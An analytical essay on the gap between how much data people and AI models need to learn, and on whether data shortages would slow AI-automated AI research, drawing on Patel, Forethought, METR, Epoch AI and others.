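Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that is roughly 210 million words by the age of 18, in line with his figure of 200 million tokens. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times his figure for a person, and 200 trillion is a million times, so his phrase "close to a million fold" fits only the upper part of his range. For Kimi K2.5, which was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, the ratio is 150,000.

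Patel finds a similar gap in driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, while Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager has had in 16 years of life. Mileage figures only partly support his estimate. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver. At 25 miles an hour, that is 8 million hours, or about 85 times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its system, which at the same speed is over 4,000 times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake, but not all of those miles are training data.

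According to Patel, teaching a model each additional skill also takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples and rubrics. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

### Evolution and the senses

A common reply is that evolution did the pretraining for people. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold it. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, though 3 billion DNA letters at two bits each take only about 0.75 gigabytes. The parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning happens within a lifetime. This is a good argument against inherited knowledge on the scale of a language model, but it doesn't show how much a compact inherited design could speed up learning. Patel adds that evolution cannot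 explain why a model that has finished pretraining still needs so many examples of each new skill.

Another reply is that children take in far more than words. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old's eyes had delivered about 57 times as much data as a large language model reads. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on LessWrong that argues against Patel's side of the question, revises his figures. LeCun allowed 80 bits per second for each fibre of the optic nerve, but a study of guinea pigs points to about 10. Each eye has about a million fibres, and the second eye adds perhaps 20% because it sees nearly the same scene. The total is

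1,000,000 × 10 × 1.2 = 12 million bits per second

A child is awake for 200 million seconds before the age of 12 and, at 12 million bits per second, receives 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits in that time. A text dataset of 40 trillion tokens, with about four bits of information in each, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child receives 15 times as much data as a model trained on the whole dataset.

Gwern (2026), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, rejects this kind of count because most of what people see is repetitive and predictable, such as the same room for hours. Estimates of the information in an image are usually a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. The LessWrong essay concedes that it makes no allowance for repetition over long periods.

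| What the comparison counts | Person | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only, low figure for the model | 200 million tokens by adulthood | 10 trillion tokens | Model gets 50,000 times as much |
| Language only, high figure for the model | 200 million tokens by adulthood | 200 trillion tokens | Model gets a million times as much |
| All the senses, a middling figure from Patel's range | 100 billion tokens by adulthood | 10 trillion tokens | Model gets 100 times as much |
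| Signals from the eyes, LessWrong essay | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | Person gets 15 times as much |

Blind people are better evidence of how much data a person needs than any of these counts. Byrnes estimates in a comment on the essay that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, yet people born blind are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that require sight. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far less than 200 million tokens of language, though he gives no measurement. So a person can do without most of the bits in the last row. But blind and deaf people still touch things, move around and see or feel the results of what they do, so their abilities don't show that a person could learn from text alone.

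### Would a large enough model close the gap?

Larger models need less data to reach the same error. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is equivalent to about one parameter, people might need less data simply because their networks are larger. But Patel argues that, under the Chinchilla scaling law, even unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed only about tenfold.

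His figure follows from the formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b. A 1% increase in parameters costs as much computing as a 1% increase in tokens. The first lowers the error from model size by about a%, and the second lowers the error from limited data by about b%. When a developer has divided the computing budget in the best way, both changes must reduce the total error equally:

a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two together are (1 + b/a) · B/D^b. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit, so that the size term vanishes. The error stays the same if the dataset shrinks to D′ tokens, where

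B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) · B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the published exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the saving is a factor of 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5. The corrected exponents give a factor of 7.1. For a model 20 times larger, the ratio between Patel's figures for the brain and for leading models, the published exponents give a factor of only about 4.5.

The result depends on the starting model. Developers train many models on far more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends, so these models have a large size term to remove. For the smallest Llama 3 model, the corrected formula gives a size term of 0.173 and a data term of 0.031, so an infinitely large model could match it with about 90 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion, over 160 times fewer. That is still 450 times what a person hears and reads, so even in this case a larger model alone wouldn't close the gap.

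Patel also says other constants would not change the nature of the result. This is true for exponents near the fitted ones, but if both were 0.1, the saving would be 1,024-fold. More importantly, the formula describes only fresh text and one training method. Kim and colleagues' ensembles beat the estimated limit for any single model, so a better method can change the curve.

The calculation can't place people on the curve, because a person with 200 million words of experience never reaches a language model's error in predicting text. Gwern notes that even GPT-2 seemed better than people at predicting the next token, though people were far better at most tasks. Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". That may be true, but the formula compares errors in predicting text and doesn't measure how much data people or models need to learn a useful skill.

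### What people bring to a new task

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes much of people's learning speed to priors, the expectations a learner has before seeing any data about the task. A newly created network has almost none. As evidence, the essay cites a 2018 experiment in which Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple platform game, as well as versions that looked different but worked the same way.

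Dubey and colleagues made different versions of the game in which they replaced meaningful objects with plain blocks, scattered distracting blocks around, or filled the background with textures that hid which surfaces and ladders a player could use. In other versions, they made objects with the same function look different, or turned the game by 90 degrees so that gravity seemed to pull sideways. Each change alone slowed people down considerably. When the researchers hid the main cues about objects all at once, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players moved almost at random, and many said they fell back on memorising what worked. A reinforcement-learning program playing a smaller, related game did about as well as before when objects lost their meanings, because it had never used them, but it slowed down when similar things no longer looked alike.

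A tenfold slowdown is large but far smaller than the 50,000-fold gap between the amounts of text that AI systems and people learn from. The players still understood space, cause and effect, and the persistence of objects, so the experiment gives only a lower limit on how much people's earlier learning helps them in games.

A network may need little training data to acquire some helpful priors. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work the essay describes, trained a network on 160 million tokens of patterns from simulated grids before any ordinary text. The network then learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without this preparation. It also did better than a network first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. The grids contained no facts about the world, so the benefit came from practice in working out a hidden rule and applying it.

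The essay makes the same argument about driving, since a teenager's 30 hours of lessons come after about 17 years of learning how the world moves. Byrnes replied that this misses his point, which is that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of games, videos and books, add 30 hours in a car and get a driver as good as a person. If anyone could, he argued, companies would have done that instead of collecting billions of miles of driving data.

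The essay accepted that some ideas are missing but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. It would need over 1,000 times as much memory as Tesla's current cars have. The cars' 16 gigabytes can hold about 32 billion parameters at most, less than a four-thousandth of the brain's estimated 150 trillion synapses. Part of the gap in driving may therefore come from the size of the computer. But this estimate is about a program nobody has built, and Byrnes's observation about what nobody can do now still stands.

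Developers have had little reason to use less data, because web text was cheap and small models trained on a lot of it cost less to run than larger ones. People are under the opposite pressure, because the amount they can experience in a lifetime limits them more than the size of their brains. The amount of data AI companies use therefore overstates how much their methods need, though the Llama calculation suggests that it does so by a factor of hundreds at most, not a million.

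### Practising in imagination

An AI system can also get by with less real experience if it learns a model of its environment, called a world model, and practises inside it. Dreamer 4, a 2025 program, learned to predict the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised inside its own predictions and became the first program to obtain diamonds, a task of thousands of steps, without playing the real game during training. Earlier programs had used 100 times as much recorded play and did worse. Dreamer 4 could learn most of how actions affect the game even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included a record of key presses and mouse movements.

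EfficientZero V2, which combines a world model with search, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play on each. On nine games, people still did better than every program in the comparison. Most of these games require long exploration before any reward. In one of them, *Private Eye*, people scored about 70,000 and EfficientZero V2 scored 100. In such games, what people already know about doors, clues and goals probably helps more than extra practice simulated by a world model.

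Byrnes objects to counting only real experience when comparing how much data AI systems and people need. If AlphaZero needed 40 million games to learn, he still considers that number important when a later program plays all but 100 of them "in its head". People can't practise at anything like that rate. His objection is right as a comparison of learning methods. But the data-bottleneck objection is about the delay in getting data from the world, which imagined games avoid. They do require computing, and someone has to build a world model accurate enough to learn from. Nobody has yet shown one for language models doing general work.

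Gwern proposes training networks of perhaps 100 trillion parameters on about 100 million words, with unusually large adjustments at each step. The idea draws on grokking, in which a small network first memorises its examples of some arithmetic and fails on new ones, then, after much longer training, solves those too. Gwern suspects that today's models rely on memorised shortcuts, while brains are large enough, and retain little enough, to find simpler general rules. The proposed model would know far fewer facts than present ones, but Gwern expects it to make fewer foolish mistakes. The tenfold limit doesn't rule this out, because it assumes ordinary training. Kim and colleagues' success with larger models and stronger regularisation gives the idea some support, but Gwern presents it as speculation and nobody has tried it at the proposed size.

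### Learning from a prompt

A trained model can sometimes learn as quickly as a person. If a user shows it one example of an unfamiliar notation or the instructions for a new programming tool, it will often use them correctly at once. In this process, called in-context learning, the text in the prompt changes the model's calculations but not its parameters. Gwern counts in-context learning among several like-for-like comparisons in which networks learn about as efficiently as people. Others include experiments that train a network on about as much data as a child gets.

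This makes it harder to say that such systems are bad at learning. An adult who picks up a new notation also relies on years of earlier study, so it is fairer to compare that adult with a trained model reading a prompt. Patel replies that to make a skill reliable and permanent, developers still have to go back to training, which takes many examples and attempts.

The two methods also differ in how much they can hold. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model's prompt limit at 1 million tokens. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, that is about 500 hours of a person's listening and reading, or a month of waking life. A new employee keeps accumulating experience after the first month, but a model with a full prompt has to drop something, summarise it or wait for its developer to train it again. Systems that could learn permanently from a few examples would remove much of this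 difference, but according to the LessWrong essay they would probably need far more computing per example.

### Better algorithms or better data?

If better learning methods had driven progress, one would expect them to keep reducing the need for data. Researchers usually measure the combined effect of methods and data, which they call software progress, by how quickly the computing needed for a given result falls. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists three estimates, in which the computing needed halves every six to eight months.

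Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, guesses that software progress, including later stages of training, reduces the computing needed for a given result about tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. He finds this puzzling because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, yet at a tenfold rate, the almost six years between them would have reduced the computing needed by a factor of about a million.

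One explanation is better data, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), drawing on experience rather than detailed evidence. Developers moved from messy web pages to text that they had filtered, rewritten or generated to teach the skills they wanted. Patel cites as further evidence how quickly open models catch up with the leading ones, within about four months by one estimate. He argues that rivals can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, but can't see its training methods. But those answers reflect better methods as well as better data, so fast copying doesn't show how much each contributed.

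A follow-up on Patel's site, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, reports an experiment that combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and scored the resulting small models on ten fairly easy tests. The newer data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If those gains were independent, together they would reduce it by a factor of 44. But the 2025 recipe and data together improved on the 2019 pair by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, so the gains overlapped or the measurements were noisy.

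Hanson and Yudkowsky had no test like this in 2008. It varies both the design and the data, and at this scale data mattered more. But the largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, two million times fewer than GPT-4. According to the write-up, many improvements to models matter mainly because they let developers train larger ones without failures. Small models may also benefit more from careful filtering because they have less capacity to spare for low-quality data.

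Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues offer a different explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and found that these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimate that others added less than another tenfold. Much of the rest depended on scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM, which carries a running memory from one token to the next. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

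Extending these trends to 10²³ operations gives a total gain of over 20,000 times, mostly from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and data. Ho points out that this extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The researchers also measured progress by prediction error on text and left out gains from better data, so their result can't show that data mattered little.

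Ho thinks both explanations are partly right but isn't convinced that the numbers add up. The experiments partly support the training-data version of the objection, because better data explains a good part of what looked like better learning methods. But most of the improved datasets were made by selecting better material from the same web scrape, not by gathering more facts. That selection is software work, which a better researcher could speed up.

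### The Moonshot case

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot provided a partial natural experiment on whether a model needs examples of a skill to learn it. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot had noticed that the model's hacking ability was rising steadily. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company traced this to security material in the data for a middle stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both because it planned to let anyone download the model. It kept general programming tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

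Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
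| K3.1 Pro, with security material removed | 81.0% |
| K3.1 Pro, with security material kept | 90.5% |

The version without the material still made 83% of the gain over K3. This counts against the strong claim that a model improves at a skill only when developers supply examples of that skill. But removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

Several things confound the comparison:

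- Both versions began as K3, so each kept whatever K3 had already learned about security.
- K3.1 Pro received much more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of fields. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that on an independent test of work in a computer's command line, its score rose from 13% to 67%. The gain over K3 therefore combines better general skill with anything specific to hacking.
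- Programming and hacking overlap. A model that learns to trace why a program crashes has learned part of how to attack it, so the ordinary programming tasks may have taught much of what Moonshot removed.
- The announcement doesn't say how much data Moonshot removed, which makes it impossible to work out what each example was worth.

The comparison between the two K3.1 versions is more informative than either version's lead over K3. It suggests that skills transfer well between neighbouring fields where a developer has plenty of practice tasks. It provides little evidence about skills such as running a factory's machines, which have no neighbouring field with plenty of practice tasks. A cleaner test would train two models from scratch with the same amount of computing power, leave all security text out of one model's training data, and measure both on hacking and on unrelated work.

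### When inefficient learning still pays

Patel accepts that poor sample efficiency may not matter much commercially. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer would never finish, and even a trained programmer can do only one job at a time. A company trains a model once and runs many copies. If training costs $1 billion and the model handles 10 billion sessions, training costs ten cents a session.

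A model trained on 30 trillion tokens has been trained on as much language as 150,000 people hear and read while growing up. If it does the work of more than 150,000 people, it has used less language per worker than a person does, although it learned far less from each word.

If only 50 people in the world do a job, or its rules change every month, a company may never recover the cost of collecting training examples. Patel expects such unfamiliar problems to keep people employed even in software, and says he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. According to the LessWrong essay, people will keep a lasting advantage only where automating the work costs more than their wages and the work changes faster than developers can retrain a model or supply enough context in a prompt.

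The gap between how much data people and machines need can support arguments for or against fast takeoff. Byrnes takes the brain as proof that far better learning algorithms exist, and guesses that someone could train a human-level AI on a single gaming graphics card. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, also thinks something fundamental is missing but concludes that human-level AI isn't close, because nobody knows how to supply it. The LessWrong essay rejects both conclusions and predicts gains from known methods that mostly use more computing. Patel notes that AI companies hope to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find more efficient ways to learn.

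Until somebody finds a way for AI systems to learn from fewer examples, the delay depends on how quickly the examples can be produced. A model that needs 10,000 attempts at a programming task can make them in parallel within hours. If each attempt means growing cells for a week, a laboratory with room for 100 cultures would need almost two years to make 10,000 attempts. A learner that needed only 100 attempts could finish in a week.

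## Would a shortage of data slow AI systems that do AI research?

A shortage of data should slow progress less in AI research than in most fields, because its experiments mostly run on computers, many finish within hours or days, and the companies that want to automate it already employ many of its experts. Defenders of fast takeoff therefore tend to expect a software intelligence explosion to start there. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from past trends that the feedback between better AI and faster research could outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Forethought asked whether a lack of data would hinder this in its essay of 8 September 2026. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow there, makes a similar argument in *Transformer*.

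Forethought says the explosion starts at "AI-human parity", the point at which a company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. People and AI systems are good at different things, so Forethought guesses that at parity the two together would supply about ten times as much research labour as the people alone. If labour and computing matter about equally, software progress would be about three times as fast (the square root of ten), and overall AI progress about twice as fast.

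### Forethought's case

Training datasets have grown by orders of magnitude, but they can't keep doing so on fixed hardware, because larger datasets take more computing to process. Forethought replies that forecasts of a software intelligence explosion don't depend on such growth. The forecasts extend the trend of software progress, in which developers reach the same ability with less computing and less data. Developers need many experiments to find improvements, but they can reuse the same data in each one.

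Forethought takes the quality of data more seriously. So far, developers have raised quality mostly by drawing on what people already know. They filter out bad pages, build RL environments from existing software and pay experts for demonstrations. OpenAI, for instance, reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. These methods can raise data only to the level of the best people. To go further, an AI system has to construct better examples than any it has seen, perhaps by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training its successor to reach the same answer quickly. Forethought expects this to work, because hard problems are often easier to set and check than to solve, but it expects slower progress.

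New techniques create a different problem, which Forethought calls the paradigm tax. Today's models can work with the transformer because people have written millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that explain or use it. If an AI system invents something equally important, there will be no such literature to train the next model on. The inventor's own paper won't be enough, because present systems need many varied examples of an idea to learn it. The company can have its AI systems write the missing tutorials and exercises, which uses computing power, or it can avoid promising techniques that its models don't handle well. Either choice slows research. The tax ends once AI systems can master a new idea from a few examples, which Forethought expects only late in the explosion.

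Forethought would be surprised if these effects made the explosion take more than twice as long. The essay doesn't derive this figure, but the experiment on Patel's site gives a rough check on the part that comes from data quality. In that experiment, newer data cut the computing needed 12-fold, or 3.6 halvings, and newer training recipes cut it 3.7-fold, or 1.9 halvings. If the two effects were independent, data supplied about 65% of the progress.

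Suppose that above the human level recipes go on improving at their old pace and data improves at half its old pace. Each step then takes

1 / (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5) ≈ 1.5 times as long.

If data stopped improving, each step would take almost three times as long. To keep the slowdown below twofold, data would have to keep improving at no less than about a quarter of its old rate. This is plausible, but far from certain. The figures come from very small models, and much of the gain came from selecting better web pages, which cannot produce anything better than the best page.

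### An equal handicap and a growing one

According to Forethought, these problems make every step harder by roughly the same amount, so they slow the explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose, for example, that three successive improvements of equal size would take 12, 9 and 6.75 months if data were plentiful, each taking three quarters as long as the one before.

| Effect of the data shortage | First step | Second step | Third step |
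|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 9 months | 6.75 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 months | 13.5 months | 10.1 months |
| The first step takes 50% longer, and the multiplier grows by 40% per step | 18 months | 18.9 months | 19.8 months |

Forethought is right about the second row, where the steps still get shorter. In the third row, the shortage multiplies the time for successive steps by 1.5, 2.1 and 2.94, so the steps get longer. Without the shortage, each step would take 0.75 times as long as the one before. With these numbers, progress keeps accelerating only if the multiplier grows by less than a third per step, because 0.75 × 4/3 = 1.

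The steeper the acceleration, the more the handicap would have to grow to cancel it. In Forethought's example, AI takes 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. A constant handicap stretches these to 6 and 1.5 months. For the second step to take as long as the first, the handicap would have to quadruple between them.

Progress can also accelerate without limit and still be too slow to count as a fast takeoff. If the steps in each row kept shrinking by that row's ratio forever, they would add up to 48 months in the first row and 72 months in the second.

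This handicap might grow over time, because new techniques build on one another, and a system that only half understood the first would start the second at a greater disadvantage. It might also shrink, because an intelligence explosion ought to produce better learning methods, which would make each new technique easier to master. Another point in favour of AI, which Forethought credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, is that nobody has ten years' experience with a brand-new technique, while thousands of copies of an AI system could read everything about it and practise in parallel.

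Forethought points out that the quality of training data in many areas is already close to the level of the best people. If software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, reaching that level probably has little effect. Forethought also considers that data might get steadily harder to improve up to the human level and no harder after that, in which case progress would speed up more than expected once AI had passed that level. It thinks a single drop in speed is more likely.

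AI companies could measure the paradigm tax now by taking techniques that appeared after a model's training ended and counting how many generated examples, and how much computing, the model needs to use each technique as reliably as an older one. Repeating the test with a series of techniques that build on one another would show whether those amounts rise, fall or stay the same.

### Data or computing?

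Some of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion are about computing power rather than data. If software efficiency doubles r times each time research effort doubles, progress accelerates when r is above one and slows down when r is below one. A shortage that slows research by a constant factor leaves r unchanged, but one that slows it by a growing factor lowers r. Estimates of r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models range from below one to above one, with wide margins of error.

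Forethought accepts that some improvements work better in larger training runs, and that software progress might be only half as fast if training runs stopped growing. That would halve r, so an r of 1.4 would fall to 0.7 and the explosion would fizzle out. Forethought says this could "very plausibly" block an explosion, but counts it as a limit on computing because the fixed input is hardware. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured gains in efficiency depended on scale, which makes this a serious worry.

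The limit on experiments is similar. Spending at AI companies suggests that computing accounts for two thirds of research progress. If so, and if only the amount of labour grows, r falls to a third of its value. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting to use them.

Forethought's distinction clarifies the argument, but in practice a shortage of one input can cause a shortage of the other. Most methods for stretching a fixed stock of text use far more computing, as does generating new examples. Suppose a company spends 20% of its computing on making data, in line with the guesses that Transformer cites. If each step of progress required twice as much computing for data as the last, that share would rise to 40% and then 80%, leaving 60% and then 20% for everything else. The company would seem to be short of computing, but the cause would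 be that data had become harder to make.

Defenders could answer that better software would also reduce the computing needed to generate data. If companies published the share of their computing that they use for data, the figures would show which effect is stronger.

Because past records mix the two inputs, some researchers want experiments. One proposal is to give research teams random computing budgets and compare how much they discover. Another is to test whether methods found in small training runs still help in large ones. A third is to vary the data and the training method separately, as the experiment on Patel's site did at a very small scale. Testing whether such results hold in the largest training runs would require a run of that size, which few organisations can afford.

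### Research skills that few people have recorded

Critics have a stronger case about the period before parity. Forethought largely agrees with them, and considers it plausible that data shortages could delay the automation of AI research. The web contains plenty of code but much less that demonstrates research taste, which is good judgement about which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A published paper usually describes the idea that worked and omits the many that the researcher quickly dropped.

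Forethought also thinks that skills learned through reinforcement learning (RL) still transfer poorly to other tasks. If that continues, companies may need separate training data for most parts of the research process. They might have to record researchers' screens or build RL environments for each one.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance research group GovAI, argues in the publication Transformer that AI research includes skills people learn only through practice, such as coordinating dozens of parallel projects and running computing clusters "the size of small cities". He thinks a more efficient learner wouldn't solve the problem, because much of the data doesn't exist. He also thinks even a very good automated researcher would probably be worst at inventing new paradigms.

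Reed's argument is strongest for skills that depend on one organisation's experience. It is weaker for designing experiments, because an AI system can practise on real problems and see the results within hours. Forethought stresses that AI companies have complete access to the work they want to automate, so they can see where their models fail and write tests or examples for those failures.

One reader of the essay on Forethought's newsletter objected more specifically that good taste has to change as research advances, and that researchers keep theirs up to date by learning from a few recent results. The reader doubted that progress could accelerate on fixed hardware before AI systems learned about as efficiently as people do. Forethought addresses a similar point in a footnote, arguing that people would keep doing the parts of the work with little data, and that AI systems could reach parity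 overall by being much better at the rest. That defends the claim that parity will arrive, but people would still set the pace for those parts until AI systems learned to do them.

Two recent tests suggest that AI systems do lack some of this judgement. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research literature in four fields up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with human papers published in those fields in 2026. On a weighted scale, the human papers shared only 11% to 14% of their ideas with each other. The proposals' overlap with the human papers was only 18% of that level.

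The agents often chose the same problems as people, for similar reasons, but rarely the same concrete approach or research plan. To test whether the proposals that matched no human paper were good ideas that people had missed, Zhong and colleagues had experts rate proposals and real papers without knowing which were which. The experts gave the unmatched proposals the lowest ratings.

Agents with a detailed map of their field matched human research barely better than agents without one, and models trained before 2026 matched more of the 2026 ideas than later models that might have seen the papers. This suggests that more finished papers wouldn't close the gap between the agents and human researchers. It fits the critics' view that the useful data is a record of how researchers work, though it could also mean that present models make poor use of what they read. The test may understate what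 the leading systems can do, since the six models included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The human researchers also had an advantage because, unlike the agents, they could read each other's work during 2026.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can recognise a good research proposal. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with their choices 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The way the test was built also shows why such data is scarce. Researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and only 92 pairs remained after Baig and colleagues removed the doubtful cases.

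### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, accepts that AI is already improving AI but doesn't expect a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, he argues that the feedback loop loses efficiency as it runs, so progress will look more linear than exponential. Most of his reasons concern how research is organised rather than data.

Lambert thinks the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test set. The best researchers have to make many ideas work together without damaging anything else, and he estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He compares the present excitement to the interest in AutoML, an earlier attempt to have programs design and tune neural networks. That interest was immense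 while he was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, but AutoML never changed how he worked.

He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel. A researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, and some can direct 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 different tasks a day. He expects AI managers to have the same problem before long. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Zhong and colleagues found some support for this. Groups of agents up to 17 times larger still levelled off far below the human level.

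This second argument is close to the information-theory version of the objection, but the agents in an AI company also run experiments, and each result gives them information that none of them had before. The speed at which they get results depends on computing power, which Lambert expects people to keep rationing. He doubts that companies will give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of chips to run their own experiments.

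Lambert shares Reed's doubt about new paradigms. He expects AI to make the industry extremely good at small improvements but worries that this won't produce new kinds of system, such as models that learn continually. He predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step without being the start of a takeoff. If progress sped up once and then sped up again soon after, instead of holding steady, that would count against his view.

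### How fast is AI research going?

The first such rise seems to have happened. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

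METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This would be important evidence against the data-bottleneck objection if outsiders could examine the basis for it, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't tell what METR concluded about data in particular.

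The estimate shows that a shortage of data did not keep Anthropic from doubling its pace. But the training-data version of the objection predicts the least trouble on well-specified tasks, because programs can check the answers. The estimate provides little evidence about work that is hard to check.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working if software is responsible for doubling the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Part of AI progress comes from growth in computing, so software progress must be perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If research depends equally on labour and on computing for experiments, labour has to grow by the square of the gain in software progress, or by a factor of four to nine. Improvements also get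 harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the present factor for labour at about ten. Anthropic's staff put it at about 12.

On these figures, roughly ten times as much effective labour has produced only twice as much progress. Cotra's calculation attributes the whole difference to computing and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, with no separate term for data. If a lack of good training examples were also slowing research, the figures could be the same, so they can't show how much each cause contributes.

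Cotra's factor of ten matches Forethought's guess for the extra labour available at parity. Both calculations assume that labour and computing matter equally, so the match is weak evidence that Anthropic has reached parity. If it has, or soon will, the slowdowns that Forethought predicts should begin to appear within the next year or two.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The statement is a forecast with no new measurements, but it implies that Anthropic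 doesn't expect a shortage of data, or anything else, to prevent such acceleration soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Work without an automatic score

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' AI R&D abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

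In November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. But Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. People had to grade the results by hand, so developers can't easily generate practice for this kind of work. The training-data version of the objection predicts this weakness, but Epoch's test didn't vary the training data. The models may have failed for other reasons, such as having too little context about the organisation.

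### Learning more from each experiment

The most direct evidence on data comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that measures how much a researcher gets out of each experiment. It has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data for pretraining. A model or a human expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one chip. If an expert needed 40 hours to reach some score and a model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

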